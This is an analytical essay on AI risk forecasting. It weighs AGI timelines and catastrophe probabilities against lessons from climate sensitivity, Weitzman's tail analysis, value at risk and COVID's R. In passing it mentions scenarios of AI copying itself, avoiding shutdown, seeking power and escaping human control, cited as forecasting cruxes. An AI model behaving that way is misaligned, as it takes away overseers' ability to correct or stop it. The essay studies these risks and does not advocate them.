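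Other changes in forecasts are noise. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked at the numbers more closely and found that their views were close to Lifland's. They admitted that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

The range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C for climate sensitivity lasted for decades partly because the sensitivity itself hardly changes. A forecaster who kept the same AGI date through the past six years would have ignored a great deal of evidence. A timeline median cannot serve as an anchoring device, because anyone who bases an argument on it may have to revise that argument every quarter.

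Forecasters can remove one reason their dates shift by stating what they assume about policy. Until August 2026, the AI Futures team had not settled whether its dates allowed for government intervention, and some members assumed there would be none. All of its forecasts now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues think this is more informative than guessing how much people will slow down, and it resembles a climate projection for a fixed path of emissions. But the dates still depend on how much companies invest. The team also wants developers to pause or slow down, and if they did, nobody could check the forecasts against what happened.

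### The dispute over probabilities of catastrophe

Estimating the probability of catastrophe requires all the assumptions behind a timeline, plus others about what powerful AI would do and how well people would control it. In the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the question's wording. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on such estimates. They reason that a state must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a probability can justify this only if it comes from a sound method.

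One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. The choice of class always involves judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the problem is a matter of degree. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been unprecedented but could count as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from a treaty. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

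The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has defended giving probabilities to unique events, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with his defence. They object to using these particular estimates in public policy, so a reply to them has to show that the estimates are good, not just meaningful.

A forecaster without a reference class can still rely on a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to impacts large enough to threaten humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. Some forecasters have estimated when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption were right, it would not show whether people would lose control of AI.

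A commenter on their essay added that AI risk has no clear baseline without safety work, because AI companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making a useful product. Astronomers, by contrast, can calculate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect them, and climate scientists can project warming without policies to reduce emissions. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI might think that the danger is small, or that it is enormous but people will probably deal with it. These beliefs have different implications for policy.

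Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasters are guessing, because they have no past cases or theory to work from, and that their guesses vary enormously. They cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022, in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but their written reasons contained little quantitative modelling.

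Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good record on other questions is a reason to trust one forecaster over another, because ordinary scores barely penalize overstating small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below ε = 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only a fraction ε of events. Under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, their average scores then differ by about ε², while chance makes each score vary far more. Telling them apart takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, which is a hundred million for ε = 1%.

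That number applies only if the two forecasters predict different events. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both in nearly the same way, and roughly 100,000 questions would give a 95% chance of identifying the better forecaster. If every question had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Forecasting sites could run such a test, so overstatement of small risks can sometimes be detected. But skill at judging the chance of a rare banking failure might not carry over to human extinction, and statistics can't resolve that part of the objection.

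Forecasters can at least test the earlier steps of their reasoning. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario against events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75%. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting milestones because it allows this kind of check, but they warn that a milestone precise enough to score may mean little. For example, they agreed with Metaculus forecasters, who gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

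Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Grace and colleagues checked their survey for selection bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates, but that check can't detect bias in who enters the profession. Some tournaments also reward people for predicting one another's forecasts, because questions about 2100 can't be settled yet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect participants in future tournaments to start from the published medians. Estimates could then converge without any new evidence, as critics suspected had happened with the climate range.

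Critics' most persuasive objection is to the policy conclusion Narayanan and Kapoor draw from their argument. The pair oppose restricting AI development and say that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. Another commenter replied that this is also a judgement about extinction risk and is open to the same doubts. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter asked why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that if 30% of experts expected an aeroplane to explode, the lack of consensus would be no reason to board it. The comparison holds only if the 30% have grounds for their fear, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute, but it does show that people who reject a probability estimate still have to decide what to do.

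### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI risk. It recruited 22 participants, 11 concerned about AI and 11 sceptical, and had them read, debate and forecast for eight weeks. The sceptics included nine superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider effective altruism movement. All the participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

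| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The groups' estimates began 250-fold apart and ended about 170-fold apart. The debate explains only part of this narrowing, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

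The institute also asked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. In its example of a fairly strong crux, a concerned person puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% and gives the crux event a 20% chance of happening. If the event happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. The weighted average is still 25%, as it must be for a consistent forecaster.

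One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and its absence would reassure the concerned group. But the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or about 5%. People often argue about economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, but these mattered less. The most informative questions for the concerned group were about research on aligning AI with human intentions, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

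Most of the disagreement was about the more distant future. Both groups gave around a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups nearly agreed on the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, with the concerned group at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The sceptics generally started from the expectation that the world changes slowly and from a distrust of long chains of theoretical argument, while the concerned group started from the example of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

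Twenty-two people are too few to represent expert opinion, but the experiment weakens the case for joint estimation. Conflicting estimates of climate sensitivity led scientists to study the pattern effect. For AI catastrophe, however, two groups with the same question, definition and reading material found no study they could carry out by 2030 that would bring their estimates much closer.

Some of the sceptics still thought the risk was unacceptable. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. On that view, governments don't need a precise number. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if even a 1% risk would justify drastic measures, a government needs very good reasons to believe the figure is 1% and not 0.01%.

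### Timing preparation and ranking risks

A timeline median can help a government decide when to start preparing, as long as the government does not treat the date as a deadline. Suppose a government began a four-year programme to prepare for AGI in January 2026, relying on Kokotajlo's median of December 2030. It would have expected to finish eleven months before that date. By November, Kokotajlo's team estimated a 35 to 65% chance that the same kind of AI would arrive before 2028, two years before the programme was due to end.

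A government that aims to be ready by the median date accepts a 50% chance of being late, even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated. In December 2025, Lifland's median date for the arrival of the Automated Coder was mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027. On that forecast, anyone who wanted a 90% chance of being ready had to plan for mid-2027, five years before the median. Mowshowitz adds that a plan should also work if the crucial events come after 2027.

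A probability of catastrophe is more useful than a median timeline for comparing AI with other dangers. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and a 2% chance if progress is slow. In the rapid case, the chance from any cause was 15%. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid case and about 30% in the slow one.

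The ranking can hold even when the individual numbers are badly wrong. If forecasters overstate every kind of catastrophe by the same factor, AI's share does not change. Correcting a bias specific to AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, would reduce that share. In the rapid case, all other causes combined account for roughly 5 percentage points of the experts' total. If the experts had overstated the risk from AI tenfold, the corrected figure would be 1%, still about a sixth of the new total. That would be enough to keep AI on a government's list of serious risks. To choose between funding safety tests and limiting training, the government would also need to know how much each measure would reduce the risk.

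## What is lost when uncertainty is compressed into one number

A probability of catastrophe can be good enough to put AI on a government's list of serious risks but still leave out much of what the government needs to know. Two forecasts with the same headline figure can imply very different amounts of harm. Once a figure is well known, people also copy it, aim for it or forget the choices that went into it. The fifth premise of the argument for convergence holds only if the gains from a shared number outweigh these losses.

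### The spread around the centre

Suppose two assessments both expect 3 °C of warming, with symmetric uncertainty around that figure. The standard deviation is 0.5 °C in one and 1.5 °C in the other. If damage grows with the cube of warming T, the expected damage for a symmetric distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

E[T³] = μ³ + 3μσ²

The narrower assessment implies 27 + 2.25 = 29.25 units of expected damage, and the wider one implies 27 + 20.25 = 47.25, which is 62% more. A government that knew only the 3 °C figure would plan for 27. The spread would make no difference if damage rose in proportion to warming, so the loss from publishing only the central estimate depends on how disproportionately damage rises.

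Publishing the standard deviation as well would solve the problem in this example, but a measure of spread may leave out the far tail. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two distributions that give nearly the same chance of at least 4.5 °C of warming. One has a thin tail, where probabilities fall exponentially or faster as warming rises, and the other has a fat tail, where they fall more slowly.

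| Warming of at least | Chance with a thin tail | Chance with a fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 °C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 6 °C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10 °C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20 °C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

Pindyck knew of no data that could show which kind of distribution was right.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that the far tail could matter more than everything else in the economics of climate change. If economists knew exactly how widely outcomes varied, they could use a bell curve, which has a thin tail. But they have to estimate the variation from a finite number of observations, so they must allow for the chance that it is larger than they think. Averaging over the possible amounts of variation produces a distribution with a fat tail, even if the distribution for each amount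 has a thin one.

The other half of the argument is that, under a standard economic formula, the value of one more unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. In Weitzman's model, this value rises faster than the probability of such low consumption falls. The expected benefit of protecting future consumption is then infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it implies that society should give up almost all its income for a slight reduction in warming. Weitzman drew the milder conclusion that a cost-benefit analysis can't be trusted if it leaves out the tail beyond some convenient point.

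To illustrate how large the tail might be, Weitzman pooled 22 studies of climate sensitivity and got about a 5% chance of a value above 7 °C and a 1% chance of one above 10 °C. When he added the greenhouse gases that warming itself might release from soils and wetlands, the 5% and 1% thresholds rose to roughly 10 °C and 20 °C of eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and they now look much too high, since the IPCC's 2021 assessment put the top of its 90% range for climate sensitivity at 5 °C.

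Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that a fat tail produces the infinite result only if it is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. He also argues that the formula for the value of consumption has absurd implications. For example, it implies that society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10 to the power of a million. Nordhaus adds that the theorem does not model policies. If no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes would not affect the choice between policies. Anthoff and Tol (2022), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, looked for sufficiently fat tails in estimates of the cost of carbon emissions from three economic models of climate change. The results from two models did not support the theorem, and those from the third did so only at low discount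 rates, which give more weight to the distant future.

Pindyck accepts that tails may be fat but limits the value of an extra unit of consumption, since even the end of civilisation is not infinitely bad. In his example, 10 °C of warming destroys 91% of consumption. The next table uses his formulas to show the expected value of an extra unit of consumption with the limit set at different temperatures. In a world that does not warm, that value is 1.

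| Warming at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10 °C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20 °C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

Pindyck is right that a limit removes the infinity, and that a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one. But Weitzman had foreseen this reply and said that the resulting number would depend heavily on where economists set the limit, as the fat-tail column shows. How bad the worst outcomes are is partly a moral question, which climate science cannot settle.

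Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among a few possible disasters other than climate change. He felt that none was nearly as critical, though he admitted that this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition". In AI forecasting, a headline probability of catastrophe describes the tail, but a median timeline or a central estimate of acceleration leaves it out.

### Allen and Frame's advice to stop looking

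In October 2007, the climate scientists Myles Allen and David Frame published a commentary in Science called "Call off the quest", advising scientists to stop trying to pin down the upper bound of climate sensitivity. They were responding to Roe and Baker's explanation of why high values are so hard to rule out. RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, took their chief point to be that committing to a specific threshold was probably a bad idea. The upper bound matters most to a government that plans to hold greenhouse gases at a chosen concentration for centuries. If governments instead cut emissions further whenever warming exceeds expectations, they can limit the damage without learning the exact sensitivity.

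Knutti and Hegerl (2008) similarly thought the upper limit would be harder to establish, but noted that policymakers could already use the well-supported lower limit and the rate of warming. Both pieces are good arguments against waiting for a precise number. But the commentary was too pessimistic about future research, because scientists later lowered the upper limit by combining several kinds of evidence.

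The advice also assumes that warning signs arrive well before the worst harm. The ocean delays warming, especially if climate sensitivity is high, so governments would probably have decades to adjust. Some simulations of AI progress go from automated research to superintelligence within months. If those simulations are right, a government could not rely on correcting its policy later, and the fastest speeds in the forecast range would matter more than the central estimate.

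### Four headline figures from one survey

Even forecasters who agree on a model and its inputs can publish very different numbers. Alex Bates showed this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a 2022 contest on AI forecasting. The essay uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which an AI catastrophe requires six things to happen in turn. For example, safe systems must be harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones, and an AI must gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

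Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, assuming that the earlier steps had occurred and that someone had built artificial general intelligence. The average answers were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%. Multiplied together, they give an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

Bates then applied a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why humans have not found alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another at random for the second, and so on, then multiplies the six answers. Each product is the risk in one simulated world, and Bates generated 5,000 such worlds.

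| Summary | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Average of respondents' own overall estimates | 23.2% |
| Product of the six average answers | 18.7% |
| Median simulated world | Just under 3% |
| Geometric mean of the simulated worlds | 1.6% |

Very small values pull a geometric mean down sharply. About 5% of the simulated worlds had a risk of 50% or more, and these worlds raise the ordinary average much more than the geometric mean. One low answer is enough to make a world fairly safe, because the answers are multiplied. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that unchanged.

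The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from switching to the geometric mean, though the essay presents it as the result of taking uncertainty into account. When the draws are independent, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the arithmetic means, so simulating the uncertainty should leave that mean near 18.7%.

The right mean depends on the question. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. The ordinary average is about 10%, and the geometric mean is 1.4%. In a thousand such cases, about a hundred catastrophes would occur, and an insurer who had used the geometric mean and charged for only 14 would go bankrupt. So estimating expected harm requires the ordinary average. The geometric mean gives a better idea of the typical order of magnitude.

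The method's other weak point is its assumption that parameters are independent. Bates admits that it is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Suppose a model has two steps, and on each step half of the respondents answer 90% and half answer 10%. The middle column below shows the results of mixing the answers at random, and the right column shows the results if pessimists on one step are always pessimists on the other.

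| Measure | Independent answers | Perfectly correlated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average risk | 25% | 41% |
| Geometric mean risk | 9% | 9% |
| Share of worlds with a risk below 3% | 25% | 50% |

Correlation between the steps leaves the geometric mean unchanged but can greatly raise the expected risk. This may partly explain why the survey respondents' own overall estimates averaged 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the steps. Among the 14 self-described experts the gap was wider, at 39.1% against 29.6%. Respondents may also have included other dangers in their overall estimates.

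Bates's preferred headline was that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. That held in the full survey, but the share of worlds with a risk below 3% fell to between 35% and 40% when the analysis used only the experts' answers, and also when it used adjusted estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers. Bates also replaced answers of 0% with 1%. Left unchanged, a single zero could have made the geometric mean zero.

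Bates's essay recommends preparing separate strategies for a low-risk world and a high-risk one, and spending more to find out which we live in. This advice does not depend on the 1.6%, and any single number summarizing the 5,000 worlds would hide the reason for it.

### Averaging rival models

Bates borrows an illustration from Scott Alexander in which God flips a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if tails. The average is 5 billion, which is certain to be wrong.

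AI forecasters face a similar problem with the returns to software research, r. In the earlier example, the second thousandfold improvement in software took 40 years if r was 0.8 and nine months if it was 1.2. Averaging the two values gives an r of 1 and a wait of five years, which matches neither case. A government that prepared for five years would be far too slow if r was 1.2 and would have hurried needlessly if it was 0.8.

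A single probability can hide disagreement. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate ended with median forecasts of 20% and 0.12%. The midpoint, about 10%, represents neither group's view of how the world works.

Forecasters can avoid much of this by averaging the models' probability distributions instead of their parameters. A half-and-half mixture of the two values of r would keep both the nine months and the 40 years. Weitzman did something similar with the 22 climate studies, which is why extreme values remained in his total. He gave every study equal weight, though he admitted that some might be more reliable than others. Choosing the weights is also a judgement, and readers can't see it in a single published figure.

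The average is still useful for some decisions. If a flood will cost a city either nothing or $100 million, with equal chances, $50 million is a sensible basis for an insurance premium, even though neither outcome would cost that much.

### Herding towards a published figure

Agreement among forecasters is evidence only if they could have disagreed. Once a field has a famous number, a forecaster whose result differs from it may look for mistakes until the result comes closer to that number, while one whose result agrees stops looking. Some historians suspect that the climate sensitivity range anchored later assessments in this way.

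Suppose forecasters working independently would give estimates centered on the truth, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If each instead gives 80% weight to a published figure and 20% to their own estimate, the standard deviation shrinks to 2 points, so the forecasters appear five times as precise. But if the published figure is 10 points too high, their average will be about 8 points too high, no matter how many forecasters there are.

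Agreement on a number may have biased physicists' measurements of quantities they could observe directly. In 1941 Raymond Birge reviewed measurements of the speed of light and recommended 299,776 kilometres per second, with an error of about 4. The true value is 299,792, which differs from his by four times the stated error. Several measurements from the 1930s had agreed on a value that was too low, and one explanation is that experimenters checked unexpected results more carefully than expected ones.

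The best defence against herding is to collect estimates before participants see one another's, and to publish the individual answers. Particle physicists often go further by hiding the result from themselves until they have chosen their methods. Neither precaution works well when everyone in the field already knows the headline number.

### Goodhart's law and value at risk

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when authorities use it to control people. He was writing about monetary policy, but Goodhart's law now covers any measure that loses its meaning because people have a reason to improve the score. For example, AI developers could raise their models' time horizons by training on tasks like METR's, without improving them as much at other work.

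Banks summarize their trading risk in one number called value at risk, or VaR, which is the loss they expect to exceed only on a stated small share of days. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $100 million should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. JPMorgan developed the measure partly so that its chief executive could see the whole bank's risk in one figure each afternoon, and published its method in 1994. From the late 1990s, international rules let large banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they had to hold against trading losses.

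A 99% VaR shows where the worst 1% of days begins but not how bad those days are. Suppose a trader sells insurance that pays out $1 billion if an event with a 0.5% daily chance occurs. The expected cost is $5 million a day, but on its own the trade has a 99% VaR of zero, because the loss occurs less often than one day in a hundred. A trader whose bonus depends on profits and whose limit is set in VaR has a strong reason to sell such insurance.

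The Swiss bank UBS lost about $18.7 billion on American mortgage investments in 2007. It had bought large amounts of the safest-rated slices of mortgage securities and had protected some of them against only the first 2 to 4% of losses. Past prices suggested that this was enough, so the bank's risk system treated those positions as fully hedged. That August, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said his firm was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. Under a bell curve, even one such day has a probability far below one in 10¹⁰⁰, so the bell curve was clearly wrong. Weitzman, in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, draws the same lesson from the crisis for finance and climate change.

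VaR did not cause the crisis alone, and a bank without it might have judged its risks even less carefully. Regulators eventually replaced it for trading capital with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. Expected shortfall counts the size of extreme losses, which removes the simplest way of gaming VaR. But it still depends on a model of events that banks have rarely seen, and the banks that calculate it have an incentive to keep it low.

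### What the reproduction number counted

The reproduction number, R, was the most prominent figure in COVID-19 policy during 2020. It is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. An epidemic grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. In April 2020 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, explained why small differences in R mattered. She said German hospitals would reach their limits in October if R was 1.1, in July if it was 1.2, and in June if it was 1.3.

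R does not show how many people are infected. If one country has 50,000 infected people and an R of 0.9, about 33,000 people will be newly infected four rounds of transmission later. If another has 100 infected people and an R of 1.2, the figure will be about 200, so the country with the lower R has a much larger problem. When cases are few, one outbreak can also dominate the average. On 21 June 2020 Germany's estimate jumped to 2.88, largely because more than 1,300 workers at a single meat plant had tested positive. The outbreak called for action around the plant rather than across the whole country.

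Transmission was also very uneven. Early research suggested that roughly 10% of infected people caused 80% of the spread. With an R of 2.5 and that degree of unevenness, about 72% of infected people infect nobody. If everyone were equally infectious, only 8% would infect nobody, by chance. Both epidemics have the same R, but banning large gatherings would slow the uneven one much more.

R also contains a judgement about which harms count, because it gives every infection the same weight. An early analysis put the risk of dying from an infection at about 0.01% for a 25-year-old and 15% for an 85-year-old. A policy that moved infections from care homes to universities could therefore have saved many lives without lowering R. R also left out lost schooling and income. It was a good measure of spread, but it was a mistake to treat it as a measure of how well a country was doing.

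A probability of AI catastrophe depends on a judgement about what counts as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey set the threshold at the deaths of 10% of humanity, which is over 800 million people. An AI disaster that killed 400 million would not have counted, and neither would one that left everyone alive under a permanent dictatorship. Any threshold excludes some disasters, but a reader who sees only the forecast "10% by 2100" cannot tell which ones.

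### A clock without a unit

The *AI Safety Clock* from IMD, a Swiss business school, shows how a number can become prominent without measuring anything definite. IMD launched the clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight, which stands for the point at which uncontrolled artificial general intelligence could do significant harm. A year later IMD had moved it to 20 minutes, and in March 2026 to 18.

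IMD tracks how sophisticated AI is, how independently it acts, how far it can affect the physical world and how it is regulated. It uses a private dashboard that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and combines the results with expert opinion. But a minute on the clock is neither a length of time nor a probability. The clock moved 11 minutes in its first 18 months, and at that rate it would reach midnight around September 2028, but IMD has not made that forecast, and events could not refute it.

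Other researchers therefore have nothing to estimate. The better-known Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has maintained since 1947, covers nuclear war and climate change as well as AI. ITWeb reports that it stood at 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, partly because of AI. No research could establish whether 18 minutes for AI alone is consistent with 85 seconds for all the risks the Doomsday Clock covers.

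IMD calls its clock's reading symbolic and says it wants to inform people rather than make precise forecasts. That is a fair defence of the clock as publicity. A headline parameter has to meet a higher standard, because governments would base decisions on it and scientists would need to be able to show if it was wrong.

### How far a number can be repaired

People who refuse to publish a probability still imply one through their decisions. Suppose a $1 billion safety programme would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The programme is worth its cost if the chance is above 0.02%. A government that accepts these figures and still rejects the programme is acting as if the chance were lower. Weitzman similarly criticises economists who leave out small probabilities because they are imprecise, since this amounts to setting them to zero.

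This is a good reason to state a number, but not necessarily to agree on one. The implicit probability is also hard to infer from a decision, since the government may doubt that the programme would work. But writing the number down lets critics see which assumption they disagree with.

Publishing a range with the central estimate restores some of the lost information. If both warming distributions in the first example were bell curves, their 90% ranges would be 2.2 to 3.8 °C and 0.5 to 5.5 °C, so readers could tell them apart. British government scientists published a range for the reproduction number, such as 0.7 to 0.9, by combining estimates from several modelling groups. But a range may not show how fat the tails are. Pindyck's two distributions have almost the same chance of exceeding 4.5 °C, so a range that ended there would hide a sixfold difference in the chance of 10 °C. A range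 also doesn't show whether the true value is more likely to be near the middle or near one end, as it would be if two rival models gave estimates at opposite ends and one of them was right.

A shared, well-defined number also makes errors easier to find. VaR had many faults, but anyone with a bank's daily results could check it. UBS's losses exceeded its 99% VaR more than a dozen times in the third quarter of 2007, when a correct model would probably have produced at most one such day. Herding is also easier to correct when the number is a forecast that can be proven wrong. If forecasters agreed on a wrong estimate of AI progress over the next six months, the error could become clear fairly quickly.

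The remaining losses are harder to avoid. Reporting a range does not remove the incentive to game a number, and that incentive grows as the number becomes more influential. Forecasters can state which harms they have counted, but choosing them is still not a purely scientific decision. Checking forecasts against results works best for events that happen often. UBS's VaR publicly failed its test, but only after the bank had bought the mortgages, and nobody can check a probability of human extinction in the same way.

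## Alternatives to a single number

Forecasters can make their work comparable without agreeing on a number, by running the same experiment on different models, tracking the same few indicators, or describing the same set of possible futures. Climate scientists do all three and also use a headline parameter, climate sensitivity, so a field can adopt these methods without giving up a headline parameter. Governments can also look for policies that make sense under most forecasts.

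### A shared experiment

In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), modelling centres around the world run the same experiments on their own models and put the results in a public archive. The current phase has ten core experiments. In one, carbon dioxide stays at its pre-industrial level, which shows how much each model's climate varies by itself. Another simulates the climate since 1850, so researchers can check the models against observations. Modellers estimate each model's transient climate response from a run in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, and its equilibrium climate sensitivity from one in which carbon dioxide quadruples at once.

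Those two parameters are a tiny part of what the archive contains. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers also use the archive to test models, study how the climate works, project local impacts and assess policies. A drought researcher can download the simulated rainfall without running a climate model.

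The drawback is the burden on modelling centres, which do most of the work while much of the scientific credit goes to the people who analyse the results. The published spread can also fail to include the true value. Dunne and colleagues report that observed sea temperature trends in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean were at or beyond the edge of what the previous generation of models simulated.

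An AI version could start with the AI Futures Model, Kwa's eight-parameter model and Davidson's model of takeoff. The organisers would give all three the same figures for compute, research staff and current AI ability. Each team would report the same outputs, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index score and the pace of AI research after one, three and five years.

| Experiment | Shared assumption | What it would test |
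|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Compute and staff grow at today's rates | Whether the models differ even with the same inputs |
| Step | Compute jumps tenfold, then grows at its old rate | The response to compute |
| Halt | Compute stops growing | How far progress depends on more chips |
| No AI researchers | AI does no AI research | The strength of the feedback |
| History | Compute and staff as they really were from 2023 | Whether the model reproduces known progress |

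Two models can agree about the past and still disagree sharply about a halt. Suppose that compute has been growing fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, and that the index has been rising by 14 points a year, or 3.6 points per doubling of effective compute. In model A, three-quarters of software growth (on a logarithmic scale) comes from more compute for experiments and a quarter from more researchers. In model B, the shares are reversed. Neither model includes AI researchers. If a fraction s of software growth comes from growing compute, a halt eventually reduces that growth from threefold a year to

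3^(1−s)

This is 1.3-fold a year in model A and 2.3-fold in model B.

| Experiment | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14 points a year | 14 points a year |
| Step | Eventually 18 points above baseline | Eventually 14 points above baseline |
| Halt | Eventually 1.4 points a year | Eventually 4.3 points a year |

The step adds about 12 points directly in both models, and the extra experiments later add 6 more in model A and 2 in model B. The halt separates the models much better and is also the most useful experiment for a government thinking of restricting chips. If both teams published only their baseline forecasts, they would appear to agree completely.

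Forecasters have tried parts of this approach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that six years' AI progress would happen in two years. Their estimate rose from 8% to 18% when they all assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Kwa compared his model with the AI Futures Model to see which conclusions depended on the more complicated assumptions. Neither exercise gave several models a full set of common inputs.

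Comparing models in a joint project would be harder in AI forecasting than in climate science. AI forecasting models have different main variables, such as research taste in one and the share of tasks that AI can do in another. They also rely heavily on the same data from Epoch AI and METR, so close agreement between their forecasts would be weak evidence that the forecasts were right. But the models are small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and the organisers could get useful results from three or four teams in a few months.

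### A small set of indicators

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says AI performance varies too much between tasks for a single metric to capture it easily. In one study it cites, AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. The report therefore plots scores on four benchmarks in programming, mathematics and science, and lists tasks that most experts agree AI can or cannot do.

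The report also describes what experts disagree about. For example, some expect businesses to adopt AI quickly once they see productivity gains, while others think organisations and regulators will need years to adapt. It notes that rules may come too early if they assume faster adoption than occurs, or be too weak if they assume slower adoption. A government could not learn any of this from a wider error bar on a forecast.

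Specific claims also make it obvious when an assessment is out of date. In February 2026, the report listed independent multi-day projects among the things AI could not do. In November, METR's results put the leading time horizon at about a working week. The entry needs revising, although this result does not mean AI can run every week-long project.

The World Meteorological Organization summarises the state of the climate with seven indicators, including surface temperature, ocean heat and sea level. A similar set for AI could have one indicator for each step between investment and harm, such as the compute used in the largest training run, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the acceleration of AI research and the number of serious incidents. Each should track something that the others cannot, and more than one group should be able to measure it. Incident counts would be the weakest of these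 four, because they rise when more people use AI or when reporting improves, even if AI is no more dangerous.

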